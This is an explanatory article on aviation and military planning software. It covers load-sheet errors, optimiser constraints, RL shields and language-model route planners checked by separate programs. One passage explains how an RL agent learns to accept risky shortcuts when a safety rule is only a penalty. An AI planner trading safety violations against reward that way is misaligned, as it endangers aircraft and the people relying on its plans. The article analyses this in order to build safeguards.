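Using the near base saves 20,000 pounds of fuel, but a tanker that gave away 60,000 pounds would land 2,000 pounds below its reserve. An optimiser that treats the reserve as a hard constraint therefore picks the far base. If the reserve were a soft constraint that counted each missing pound as five pounds of extra fuel use, the penalty would be 10,000 pounds, less than the saving, and the optimiser would pick the near base.

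There may be a third option if part of each fighter's 10,000 pounds is for extra time on patrol, which is a preference rather than a requirement. Cutting each share to 9,500 pounds lowers the total to 57,000, which the near tanker can supply. At 6,000 pounds an hour, each fighter loses five minutes of patrol, and a commander can decide whether saving 20,000 pounds of fuel is worth that loss.

This third plan keeps every rule but leaves the tanker only 1,000 pounds above its reserve, or six minutes of flying. If the fighters arrive ten minutes late, either they get less fuel than planned or the tanker uses some of its reserve. The far tanker could wait more than two hours. A checker that reports only "pass" or "fail" would not show the planner this difference.

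### Tanker and airlift planning software

Until 2017, US planners in the Middle East used magnets on a giant whiteboard to match tankers with the aircraft they would refuel, which took five or six people more than eight hours a day. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a tool called Jigsaw cut this to one or two people for two or three hours. Planners made the matches on a touch screen, and the software helped with the fuel arithmetic. The planners remained responsible for the schedule, which then went into the daily air tasking order for the air commander's approval.

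Kessel Run, the Air Force software unit that built Jigsaw, credits it with saving more than $500 million in fuel costs and has supplied it to two NATO units. The Air Force has since moved tanker planning into the larger Kessel Run All Domain Operations Suite (KRADOS), which combines refuelling, bomber and fighter planning. AFCENT, the Air Force command for the Middle East, reports that its operations centre switched to KRADOS in November 2022 and, for the first time, built its tasking and airspace orders without the old system.

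The time savings are better documented than the quality of the plans. DOT&E's *Air Operations Center*, a report by the Pentagon's test office on fiscal year 2024, found that nobody had yet run a dedicated operational test of the upgrade that includes KRADOS. Testers had watched two usability assessments and an exercise, which gave them too little data to judge the upgrade's effectiveness. A further replacement is already being prepared, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kessel Run Launches Program for 'Next-Gen' Air Operations Center* gives June 2027 as the target for a contract.

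Planners usually schedule the receivers first and then find tankers for them. This can force a tanker that burns a lot of fuel to fly a long way to meet a time that the fighters could easily have changed. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Aerial Refueling Optimization Engine* describes a prototype that schedules both together. In test scenarios, its schedules used up to 12.6 percent less fuel than those from the two-step method. The largest saving came from scenarios with complex routes and flexible timing, where scheduling both together can help most.

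Airlift planners make similar calculations to work out how many transports a unit needs, how much fuel they will burn and where they should refuel. This can take hours or days. Retired general Paul Selva, whose company makes the ARTIV software for the Air Force's Air Mobility Command, told Breaking Defense (2024) that the software takes five to ten minutes per run. Faster runs let planners compare more options, but if a figure is wrong, planners can also produce more plans from it before anyone notices.

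### Flyways in an airline control room

An Alaska Airlines dispatcher handles about 20 flights. Before the airline adopted Flyways, a route optimiser from Air Space Intelligence, dispatchers gathered wind, weather and airspace information from as many as 19 browser tabs. Flyways shows this information on one display and alerts the dispatcher when it finds a better route, such as one that would save seven minutes through more favourable winds.

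Kwon explained in *Aerospace America* that the software learns from past conditions and the routes dispatchers chose in them. When a dispatcher rejects a suggestion, the software prompts for a reason, such as weather or a route too close to restricted airspace. The developers filter some of these answers out of the training data because a model that copied every human habit would stop finding new routes.

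A route that resembles good past routes may still need more fuel than the aircraft has on board, so the dispatcher has to confirm the fuel and the weather before releasing the flight. Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans* quotes an airline manager as saying that the dispatcher shares "joint legal responsibility" for every flight with the captain. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, told Kwon that his company's Flyways software needs no extra FAA oversight because it only assists an existing process. His argument depends on the dispatcher reviewing each plan carefully, and a dispatcher with 20 flights has limited time to do that.

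Alaska Business' *Alaska Airlines Partners with Airspace Intelligence to Optimize Air Traffic Flow* reports that in a six-month trial that began in 2020, Flyways found a possible saving on 64 percent of mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32 percent of its recommendations. Dispatchers were not approving everything, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure how well they catch errors, because they may reject a sound route when they are busy or accept a poor one.

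Alaska Airlines later reported fuel savings of 3 to 5 percent on flights longer than four hours. It calculated an average saving of 2.7 minutes per flight in the first nine months of 2022. An aviation researcher at the International Council on Clean Transportation told Kwon that this was "not a huge reduction in fuel burn", but that it was worth having for so little investment.

### Military logistics prototypes

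Military supply planners have more data to reconcile than airline dispatchers. A deployment plan can run to thousands of rows, and food, fuel and ammunition each have their own supply chain. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit awarded two contracts for prototypes of a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, which gathers data from the armed services, looks for shortfalls and timing conflicts, and recommends solutions. Planners and senior leaders decide how to respond to its warnings. Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* (2026) reports that four large organisations, including US Northern Command, will give feedback until at least March 2027.

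Lieutenant Colonel James Toomey of Northern Command told the network that the software can also list the strengths and weaknesses of a course of action without bias, whereas staff who have worked hard on one want it to win. But the software's assessment depends on data from many separate systems. If one of them has last month's fuel stocks for a port, the recommendation will be wrong even if it is unbiased.

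It isn't clear whether these prototypes use language models, but other tools do use generative software. According to the U.S. Army's *AI-Driven Sustainment in Contested Logistics*, two of these, Thunderforge and Stormbreaker, simulate several courses of action, model supply under attack and recommend how to arrange it. The Defense Post's *US Army Advances AI Tools for High-Risk Logistics Planning* describes a system from C3 AI that will forecast a brigade's needs for spare parts, fuel and munitions. The Army Research Laboratory's experimental COA-GPT drafts general battle plans and is meant to cut that work from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*.

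Some new products do not centre on a language model. Defence Blog's *Gallatin AI wins US Army contract for contested logistics software* describes one called Navigator, which combines a live map of supplies with consumption forecasts and helps staff draft plans.

In all these cases the commander, advised by the staff, still approves the plan. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that decision aids could speed up ammunition resupply and shorten the 72-hour cycle behind each day's air missions while keeping human judgement. The developers have published much more about what their tools are for than about how many of the resulting plans had enough fuel, trucks or parking.

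### The TUI load-sheet error of 2020

On 21 July 2020, a TUI Boeing 737 left Birmingham for Palma de Mallorca with 187 passengers. It weighed 1,244 kg more than its load sheet showed. A load sheet gives the final weight and balance of an aircraft, and pilots use it to calculate take-off speeds and engine thrust.

The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB, 2021) traced the error to a new version of the check-in software. Its programmers worked in a country where "Miss" meant a child and "Ms" an adult woman, so the software gave 38 women the standard child's weight of 35 kg instead of the standard woman's weight of 69 kg. At 34 kg each, the underestimate comes to 1,292 kg, which is 48 kg more than the AAIB's total. The AAIB doesn't explain the difference in its report.

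The airline had tested the upgrade with its own users, but no test covered how a passenger's title affected weight. Staff had discussed titles at training meetings that February, but nobody asked about their effect on weight.

A dispatcher and a systems manager discovered the error on 10 July, on the first flight after the upgrade, when they noticed one adult listed as a child and then found two more. Nobody filed a safety report. Staff began checking the next day's bookings each afternoon and evening, changing "Miss" to "Ms" for adults, and the airline asked check-in agents to watch for the problem. On Friday 17 July, programmers added software to make the change automatically.

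The automatic fix worked only on passengers who hadn't yet checked in, and online check-in opened 24 hours before departure. The teams correcting titles by hand didn't work that weekend. Early on Monday, passengers for Tuesday's flight began checking in before anyone had corrected their titles. A programmer was also modifying the automatic fix that day, which may have stopped it from working. Three TUI aircraft left with wrong load sheets on Tuesday, starting with the Birmingham flight.

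Its crew had a good chance to catch the error. Their flight plan showed a predicted take-off weight of 66,495 kg, but the load sheet listed 64,889 kg, a difference of 1,606 kg. The load sheet also listed 65 children, compared with 29 in the flight plan. The crew noticed both discrepancies. The captain thought 65 was high but plausible, because passengers had often changed their trips at short notice before the pandemic grounded the fleet. After a brief discussion, the crew accepted the load sheet.

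Adding the missing 1,244 kg gives a true weight of 66,133 kg. The older estimate in the flight plan was wrong by only 362 kg, so the crew had set aside the more accurate figure. The two pilots then calculated the take-off settings independently, as their procedure required. Both used the weight on the load sheet, so comparing their results could reveal an arithmetic mistake but not a wrong weight.

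The airline's manual required a new load sheet for any last-minute change above 500 kg. This error was more than twice that, but the rule applied only if somebody noticed the weight was wrong.

The weight error had little effect on the flight. The take-off speeds were one knot too low. The crew set a fan speed of 88.3 percent, though the true weight required 88.9 percent with the five-knot tailwind they had assumed as a precaution. The air was calm, so 88.2 percent was enough, and the margin they had added for wind made up for the weight error.

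Afterwards, a member of the systems team checked passengers' titles for each day's flights by hand, and operations staff compared the results with the booked passenger loads. The airline reminded agents at check-in and boarding to look for women listed as children. It made the booking check a formal procedure on 24 July and upgraded the software that produced the load sheets.

### Canberra, 2024

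A larger error got past more people in Australia. In December 2024, a Qantas 737 with 172 passengers diverted to Canberra because of storms over Sydney. Seventeen passengers got off, leaving 155. When creating the onward flight, an employee typed the aircraft code 71RA01, for the smaller Boeing 717, instead of 73RA01. The software removed 11 business-class passengers and put others on standby. The employee noticed the error almost at once and had the code corrected, but the correction didn't put the passengers back.

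The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *Passenger loading event involving Boeing 737-838, VH-XZK* (2025) describes what happened next. The airport manager closed the flight with 51 people missing from the passenger list, learned of the standby passengers soon afterwards and couldn't restore them to it. The manager assumed that load control, the office that prepares load sheets, already knew and would fix the problem.

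Load control had noticed that the numbers looked wrong and spent about 35 minutes trying to understand why. It eventually used the system's figure because airport staff had confirmed it, but those staff were themselves relying on load control.

The load sheet understated the weight by 4,291 kg. The captain noticed the lower passenger count and put it down to the people who had left in Canberra. Load control found the error about a minute after issuing the sheet, but its warning passed through several people and never reached the cockpit. The crew learned of the error 16 minutes after take-off. Safety margins in their calculations prevented any harm. Qantas now requires a headcount when passenger numbers disagree, and is giving load control a way to message crews directly.

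### How often people catch bad data

In both incidents, people saw the warning signs but explained them away, so another reminder to "check the load sheet" would do little to prevent this kind of failure.

In *Performance Data Errors in Air Carrier Operations*, a NASA study of incident reports, Berman, Dismukes and Jobe (2012) judged that mistakes by ground staff are probably at least as common as mistakes by pilots. Existing procedures or technology could in principle have caught most of the errors they examined. Many checks failed because they all drew on the same source. Two checks that each miss one error in ten will together miss only one in a hundred if they are independent, but if both use the same wrong load sheet, the second may catch nothing that the first missed.

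*FMS Data Input Errors*, a reference article on flight computers, notes that cockpit checks often confirm that a pilot entered a number correctly without testing whether the number itself is right.

Accident and incident records don't show what share of errors dispatchers and pilots catch. ATSB's *Take-off performance calculation and entry errors* lists 31 accidents and incidents between 1989 and mid-2009, but it can't show how many errors were corrected at the gate and never reported. Crews might catch half of all wrong load sheets or 99 percent of them, and these records would look much the same. An airline could estimate the share by logging every correction, including those made before departure, and auditing a sample of flights for errors that everyone missed.

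### Checking the inputs before the plan

The accidents and incidents suggest an order of work for anyone about to run a planning aid or approve its output.

1. Check the units. In 1983 an Air Canada Boeing 767 ran out of fuel in mid-flight because staff had used a conversion factor for pounds in a calculation that needed kilograms. Every weight should carry its unit from one system to the next.
2. Check what titles and other labels mean to the software. The reverse of TUI's error occurred in 2014, when a Qantas flight left Canberra with 87 primary school children, each listed at the standard adult weight of 87 kg, as ATSB's *Loading issue involving a Boeing 737, VH-VZO, at Canberra Airport* records. Place names can mislead software too: two waypoints with the same code helped to shut down the UK's automatic flight-plan processing in 2023.
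3. Look for defaults. In 2017 a handling agent in Malta didn't have the passengers' real seat positions and assumed they had spread themselves evenly through the cabin. More of them were near the front, and the AAIB found that the pilot had to pull back much harder than usual to raise the nose. Software should mark every value that it has filled in for itself.
4. Look for stale data, and for the effects of earlier corrections. Berman and colleagues describe a cargo 747 that crashed at Halifax in 2004 after its crew apparently used the previous flight's weight of 240,000 kg when the aircraft weighed about 353,000 kg. Corrections can also overshoot. At Heathrow in 2019, a computer held the same load of mail twice, a dispatcher and the cargo company each removed one entry, and the aircraft left 953 kg heavier than its load sheet showed, according to the AAIB.
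5. Compare the totals with an independent source. This could be the booked load, a headcount or weight sensors in the aircraft. In 2023 a 737 freighter at East Midlands struck its tail on take-off after its crew used the wrong load sheet, and AAIB (2024) put the difference at about 10 tonnes, which even a rough estimate of the cargo should expose.

The airline or command needs to set a limit for the last check in advance, because a crew minutes from departure can usually think of a reason why the numbers differ. Berman and colleagues recommend that staff trace any difference above a fixed threshold back through the individual entries before the aircraft leaves. With a 500 kg threshold for the difference between flight plan and load sheet, the Birmingham crew would have had to ask why their flight had 36 more children than expected.

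## Keeping generated plans within the rules

Once the fuel reserve was a hard constraint, the tanker optimiser could not choose the near base. Planners built on machine learning don't come with that guarantee. Software trained by trial and error learns to avoid penalties for breaking a rule, and a language model processes the rule like any other text, so either can still produce a plan that breaks it. Both need a separate safeguard to block such plans.

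### Optimisers

An optimiser can enforce a hard constraint only if the programmer can write it as mathematics. No-fly zones take some work because an aircraft may pass on any side of one. Suppose a zone runs from 40 to 60 metres east and from 30 to 70 metres north of the corner of a map. A drone at position (x, y) must satisfy at least one of four conditions:

x ≤ 40, x ≥ 60, y ≤ 30, y ≥ 70

In mixed-integer programming, a common form of optimisation, each condition gets a switch, which is a variable that can only be 0 or 1. With a as the first switch and M as a very large number, the first condition becomes

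x ≤ 40 + M(1 − a)

When switch a is 1, the drone has to be west of the zone. When a is 0, the right-hand side is so large that the condition has no effect. The other three conditions get switches b, c and d, and the constraint a + b + c + d ≥ 1 keeps at least one of the four switches on. The solver chooses the switches and the route together.

*LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to drones that take instructions in plain English. A small language model translates the instruction into signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold always, eventually, or until something else happens. Software turns the formula into constraints, and a solver looks for a route that satisfies them all, preferably with a margin. A tanker planner could use the same preference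 to avoid plans in which the aircraft lands with only 1,000 pounds of fuel above the reserve.

A solver of this kind can also report that no plan exists. In one simulation, a drone was instructed to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within 20 seconds. The obstacle was directly in its path, and at a maximum speed of 5 metres a second, the drone couldn't get around it in time. The solver traced the conflict to the deadline by finding a minimal set of constraints that could not all be met together. The language model then chose to relax the timing rather than the location, and the solver calculated a new deadline of 30 seconds. The software never gives the language model the option to relax an obstacle or a no-fly zone.

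Extending the deadline by ten seconds protects the no-fly zones, but the original deadline may have mattered too. A language model can only guess from the wording whether the extra time is acceptable, so a planning aid should propose the new deadline to the operator.

The solver's answer also holds only for its model of the flight. Ping and colleagues apply the constraints once a second. At full speed the drone covers five metres in that time, so it could cut up to 2.5 metres into the corner of a zone unless the planner draws the zone slightly larger.

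Some optimisers can't prove that a problem has no solution. Evolutionary methods, for example, start with a few candidate plans, vary them at random and keep the best. They can handle irregular problems that a mixed-integer solver can't, but if they find no legal plan, one may still exist.

### Reinforcement learning and shields

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (how it chooses actions) to increase the reward. Developers usually discourage losses of separation by subtracting a penalty from the reward.

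A penalty is a soft constraint, so increasing it reduces violations but doesn't rule them out. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for each minute of delay and 50 points for a loss of separation. A shortcut through traffic saves three minutes and has a 2 percent chance of causing a loss of separation. The expected penalty is 1 point, less than the 3 points saved, so the agent learns to take the shortcut. If the penalty is raised to 500 points, the expected penalty becomes 10 points and the agent stops. But it will still take a shortcut that saves the same time with a 0.5 percent risk, because the expected penalty is 2.5 points.

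Published success rates can include flights with these violations. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) counts a simulated flight as a success if the aircraft reaches its destination, even if it came closer to another aircraft than the 10 km separation standard allows. A flight ends as a near mid-air collision only if the aircraft comes within 200 metres of another. The paper reports losses of separation separately, and anyone comparing agents needs both figures.

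A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield marks every available action as allowed or forbidden, and the agent can select only allowed ones. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes shields from safety filters and run-time assurance. A safety filter changes an unsafe command as little as possible. Run-time assurance monitors the learned controller and switches to a trusted backup when the controller leaves its safe operating range, so an alarm without a backup doesn't count as run-time assurance.

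Shields have to look further ahead than the next action. A drone flying at 20 metres a second that can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 100 metres to stop. If the shield first intervenes 50 metres from a closed area directly ahead, the drone can't brake in time. The shield therefore has to keep the drone in states from which a legal action will always be available. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) argues that if the agent starts in such a state and the shield permits only actions that lead to another, the agent never reaches an unsafe one. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) goes further and derives the monitor from a mathematically proved model. Both guarantees fail if the real drone brakes more slowly than the model assumes.

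Ensuring that a drone can avoid each nearby aircraft individually doesn't ensure that it can avoid them all at once. It may be able to avoid one by turning left and another by turning right, but have no way to avoid both. Choi, Aloor and colleagues (2025) note in *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* that working out every possible combination is computationally impractical. They trained agents to stay out of positions where such clashes can arise, and used a safety filter that dealt with the most urgent pair first. In tests with small real drones and simulated air taxis, this reduced conflicts with little loss of efficiency.

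In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, Zongo and Wei (2026) simulated about 65 delivery drones at a time while an adversary distorted their satellite positions by up to 60 metres in each direction. A learned policy chose whether each drone slowed down, held its speed or sped up, and any pass within 100 metres counted as a near mid-air collision. The software used the distorted data to work out the most dangerous traffic situation that could be real. One filter blocked actions that looked unsafe in that situation, but it barely helped. Another gave the policy that situation as input and let it choose the action, which cut near mid-air collisions by 90 percent.

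The blocking filter relied on a hand-written safety score for each pair of drones:

score = d² − 100² − k·d·c

Here d is the distance between them in metres, c is their closing speed in metres a second, and k is a weight the designer picks. For two drones 150 metres apart and closing at 40 metres a second, the score is 500 (safe) if k is 2 and −5,500 (unsafe) if k is 3. The filter allowed an action only if the score would not fall too fast, and when none of the three actions qualified, it chose the one that came closest. Zongo and Wei found that the filter's performance depended heavily on how they wrote the safety condition, so the result is stronger evidence against this filter than against shields in general.

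### Rules in a prompt

Putting a rule in a language model's prompt, the text the model receives before it answers, makes a legal plan more likely, but nothing in the model prevents an illegal one.

In *End-to-End LLM Flight Planning*, Tabrizian, Aziz and colleagues (2026) measured how often models follow airspace restrictions. They gave four models the coordinates of two, four or seven no-fly zones around Dallas and Fort Worth and asked for routes for an electric aircraft. The prompt told the models to avoid the zones, check each leg for crossings, and move the waypoints if they found one. A geometric checker then tested the routes.

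| Model | Valid routes, prompt only | With examples of past routes | With past routes and a reviewing "coach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.6% | 79.1% | 88.9% |
| o4-mini | 84.4% | 88.4% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.6% | 87.1% | 93.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3% | 55.6% or less | 55.6% |

The full system did best for every model, but even its best score left about one route in sixteen invalid. Invalid routes got through because, in the published procedure, the software returns each route whether or not it passes the coach's check. The coach's verdict goes into a memory of past routes that the model can draw on later. If the software had withheld the routes that failed, no invalid route would have reached the operator, but the operator would sometimes have received no route.

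A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that never enters a blocked square of its grid, produced a valid route every time. The language models' routes stayed further from the zones and had far fewer turns, but A* had not been set up to optimize for either, and a programmer could add both to the score it minimizes. Language models are more useful for requests that nobody has turned into a formula. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes than these four, though a higher success rate would still not guarantee a valid route.

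Longer lists of rules can make a model's replies worse. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller for a recorded Cessna flight around San Francisco Bay. The shortest of their five prompts did little more than assign the role, and the longest added approved radio frequencies, prohibitions and worked examples. In one comparison, replies under the longest prompt were 35 percent less similar to the real controller's than replies under the shortest. Models started answering "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction, and each "Roger" in the conversation made another more likely.

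Across all the prompts, a language model judge gave the replies about 4.1 out of 5 for callsigns and brevity but only 2.1 for operational correctness. A human expert scored a sample about a point higher and also gave correctness the lowest score. The test covered a single flight, and the models lacked the live traffic picture that any controller would have. Even so, the replies were fluent enough that a controller could easily trust them too much.

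### A generate, check and repair loop

Alternatively, the model can propose plans and a separate program can accept them or send them back. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes an early version of this approach, in which a language model generates candidate plans and external critics check them.

Suppose a cargo drone has to fly 40 nautical miles due east at 100 knots, leaving at 09:30. It can fly 47 miles before it starts using its reserve. A firing range, closed to aircraft from 09:00 to 11:00, lies between 15 and 25 miles along the route. It extends 10 miles north of the direct line and 5 miles south. The language model may revise its draft three times.

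| Plan | Route | Checker's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Straight line, 40 miles | Breaks the range closure: inside from 09:39 to 09:45 |
| Revision 1 | Through a point 20 miles east and 12 north, 46.6 miles | Breaks the range closure: both legs clip a northern corner |
| Revision 2 | Around the north side, through points 15 and 25 miles east and 12 north, 48.4 miles | Clear of the range; breaks the fuel reserve by 1.4 miles |
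| Revision 3 | Around the south side, through points 15 and 25 miles east and 6 south, 42.3 miles | No rule broken |

Each reply names the rule and where the plan broke it, which gives the model something specific to correct. *VeriPlan* (2025), a planning tool for general users, sends its list of broken rules to the user as well as the model, so the user can spot a rule that is itself wrong.

If a second closed area lay to the south, revision 3 would fail too, and the software would send the task to a person with all four routes and the rules they broke. Without a limit on revisions, a model might alternate between a route that breaks the closure and one that breaks the fuel rule. The person has options that the model didn't, such as asking the range to hold fire for six minutes or delaying the flight until 11:00. The software should tell them it found no legal plan in four attempts. This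 doesn't prove that none exists, though a solver can sometimes prove that.

*PEACE* (Uysal, Kehrer and Panichella, 2026) describes a planning loop for drones. The model writes the whole mission as a list of commands, and a separate service checks each movement against an altitude band and a boundary around the take-off point. If a command would cross the boundary, it fails, and the model receives a description of the failure and a limited number of chances to replan. If a command sets an altitude above the limit, the service lowers it to the limit. This enforces the altitude rule but changes the plan, so the operator should see the change before take-off.

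Uysal and colleagues tried 108 instructions in simulation, including eight that tested safety violations. They describe the kinds of failure they saw but give no success rate, so their work shows that the design can run but not how often it produces a usable plan.

### How a bad plan passes the checker

The same loop could approve the straight-line route at the first attempt. Suppose the range is closed from 09:00 to 11:00 local time, which is one hour ahead of UTC, and someone enters those hours as UTC. The software will then treat the range as closed from 10:00 to 12:00 local time and allow a drone to cross it at 09:39 local time, during the actual closure.

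Language models make subtler errors when they translate written rules into logic. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested them on 112 requirements from two aerospace systems. In one case, a model treated "unless" as a simple negation when it meant "until a condition occurs". The formula was valid logic, so no error message appeared. The paper calls these mistakes "silent failures".

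The order of events is easy to lose in the same way. One of Ping and colleagues' test instructions required a drone to visit an authorization area before entering a restricted corridor. A faulty formula might require both visits without specifying their order, and a checker using it would approve a drone that entered the corridor first.

More rounds of revision don't help much with wrong plans. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025) found that revision removed most syntax errors and most cases where the solver found no plan. A wrong plan triggered no revision because the software detected no failure.

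Estimated translation error rates depend on the task. After training, Ping and colleagues' model matched the reference formula for 98 percent of about 4,000 test instructions, up from 45 percent, with roughly 80 mismatches remaining. Those instructions came from the same dataset as the training examples. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study with an error rate below 10 percent on open-ended tasks. One mistranslated closure can affect every flight the checker approves, so someone who knows the rule should read the translation before it goes into use.

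A checker can also lack a rule altogether. Tabrizian and colleagues show a route that o4-mini produced when asked to stay as far as possible from two no-fly zones. The route goes north to the edge of the permitted airspace, then east, then south. Based on its coordinates, it is about 260 km long, compared with about 164 km for a straight line between the two zones. The geometric checker passed the route and the coach approved it, but neither tested whether the battery would last or considered other traffic. Tabrizian and colleagues list both as future work.

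If a planner and a checker use the same faulty map, their results will match, just as the two pilots at Birmingham agreed when they worked from the same load sheet. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore recommends that layers of protection use partly independent evidence.

### Language models that direct traffic

The first experiments in air traffic kept language models away from safety decisions. *CHATATC* (2024) trained a conversational agent on more than 80,000 records of ground delay programmes, in which the FAA holds flights at their departure airports when the destination is short of capacity. But in the same year, Andriuškevičius and Sun connected a language model to an air traffic simulator, where it could issue commands and resolve conflicts without human help.

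The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes another 2024 project, in which researchers trained a language model to put arriving aircraft in landing order. The model reduced conflicts and total delay, even at airports where traditional methods perform poorly.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (Sharifi, Zongo and Wei, 2026) tested a harder task. Qwen-Math-7B, a small open model, controlled ten delivery drones on busy simulated routes shared with other drones that followed fixed rules. At each step it told a drone to accelerate, hold its speed or decelerate. Without further training, only 5 to 20 percent of its drones finished without a near mid-air collision, depending on the scenario. After training on correct examples, 52 to 77 percent did, and near mid-air collisions fell from 3.4–4.0 per run to 1.0–1.9. With a version trained with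 rewards instead, 27 to 57 percent of the drones finished without a near mid-air collision.

The trained model chose the right action on 88 percent of individual test questions. A flight involves many such decisions, so a model with that score can still put a large share of its drones at risk. No shield or checker screened the model's answers before the drones acted on them.

The correct examples came from a set of if-then rules that a computer could run directly, so the language model was an imperfect copy of an existing program. Sharifi and colleagues leave a fuller comparison with rule-based methods to future work. Until someone makes that comparison, the experiment is better evidence that training helps than that language models are useful for this job.

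### Project Bluebird

Most of these studies score agents with measures that the researchers chose. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic service NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, instead put its agents through an adapted version of the course that NATS gives to new controllers. The agents direct traffic by themselves, but only in a simulator called BluebirdDT, a digital twin of UK airspace. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) explains that controllers can watch a run, intervene in it and replay it.

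*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents, Hawk, which follows rules drawn from expert interviews, and Falcon, which uses an evolutionary optimiser. Each controlled three half-hour exercises that its developers had not used in training. Instructors graded the agents on safety, controlling, planning and coordination, and wrote down their reasons. An assessor then judged each skill satisfactory or unsatisfactory.

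In January 2025, Hawk failed all four criteria. Falcon passed only coordination, which covers handing aircraft to the next sector at the agreed height. Its developers had made those heights a constraint, but had not managed to express good controlling technique in the same way. In August, after changes based on the instructors' comments, Hawk passed everything except safety.

Hawk had kept every pair of aircraft apart, but its safety grade was unsatisfactory because the assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to "ensure separation". NATS teaches controllers to give instructions that stay safe even if they never get to give another. Suppose one aircraft is level at 30,000 feet and the pilot of another, below it on a crossing path, wants to climb to 32,000. A controller could approve the whole climb and plan to turn the second aircraft in three minutes, but if the radio failed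 before then, the second aircraft would climb through the first one's level. The safer instruction is to climb to 29,000 feet and wait until the paths have crossed.

A checker that tests only the planned paths would pass both instructions. To catch the unsafe one, it must also test the paths the aircraft would follow if the controller gave no further instructions.

The grades seem reasonably dependable. At least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 recordings, some of trainees and some of agents. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.59, and they agreed as closely on agents as on trainees. But the course is a first step in a controller's training, and the test left out radio speech and much of the coordination with other sectors.

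*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a newer Bluebird agent that simulates each candidate plan before issuing any instruction. The simulations include different winds, slow responses from pilots, and radio failure, modelled as 15 minutes without communication. If a manoeuvre causes a new conflict with a third aircraft, Mallard tries to fix that too, and goes back to another option if it can't.

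Mallard assumes that aircraft follow fixed parallel lanes, which keeps the number of options manageable because it chooses among lanes, heights and speeds instead of any possible heading. So far it has resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios, and controllers who reviewed its reasoning found that reasoning similar to their own. Mallard has not yet taken the assessment that Hawk failed.

### Comparing the methods

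| Method | Guarantee | Speed | Explanation | If no legal plan exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer optimiser | Keeps every constraint in its model | Can be slow in heavy traffic | Can name the constraints that clash | Reports it |
| Learned policy with a penalty | None | Fast | Little | Acts anyway |
| Learned policy with a shield | Keeps the shield's rules if its model and data are right | Fast in flight; preparation can take long | Can name the blocked action | Needs a backup action |
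| Language model alone | None | About 0.2 to 2 seconds per short reply in these tests | Fluent but unreliable | Usually writes a plan anyway |
| Language model with a checker | Accepted plans keep the checker's rules | Each revision adds a call to the model | Checker names the broken rule | Passes the task to a person |
| Rules with simulation (Mallard) | Accepted plans pass the simulated cases | Designed to replan every few seconds | Traces each instruction to a known tactic | May find none without proving it |

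Sharifi and colleagues' model took about 0.2 seconds to answer for one drone. Answering for thirty drones in turn would take about six seconds, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 120 metres. That delay would be acceptable before take-off, but not in flight when drones must stay 100 metres apart.

Kent and colleagues note that optimisers often produce legal routes that look erratic to controllers and are hard to read out over the radio. A language model, by contrast, can describe any route convincingly, even an illegal one, so an operator should give more weight to the checker's message than to the model's explanation.

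The last column matters most when the software's output doesn't show the problem. *Next-Generation LLM for UAV* (2025) describes a system whose route planner returns a straight line from start to finish when it finds no feasible route. On a map, that line could look like any other plan. Before take-off, the safe response is to return no route and explain why. In flight, the aircraft has to do something, so if every option breaks a rule, the least dangerous one may be the best choice, but the operator still needs to know which rule it breaks.

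## Verifying that an aid keeps the rules

The guarantee in a generate-and-check loop comes from the checker, so someone has to verify that the checker works. The same is true of a conflict probe, an optimiser or any other aid whose output a person can't recalculate in the time available. The table lists several kinds of evidence that developers can offer, starting with the kind that supports the strongest claim.

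| Evidence | Claim it can support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | The software keeps a stated rule in every case the model covers | Real aircraft, sensors and people may not match the model |
| Simulated encounters | An estimated failure rate for a described population of encounters | The population may be unrealistic |
| Replay of recorded traffic | How the aid handles traffic that really occurred | Recorded aircraft can't react to the aid |
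| Shadow mode | Whether the aid works with live data | Few rare events, and nobody acts on the output |
| Compliance with a development standard | The developers followed a disciplined process | Says little about any particular plan |

The methods rank in roughly the reverse order for realism. A proof describes idealised aircraft, whereas shadow mode tests the actual software by running it on its live data feed without letting its output affect operations. A developer therefore needs more than one kind of verification.

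Most published proofs in this field concern systems that keep two aircraft apart, because the rules for those systems are short and exact. Nobody can prove anything comparable about a congestion forecast, which depends on how storms grow and when passengers finish boarding.

### DAIDALUS

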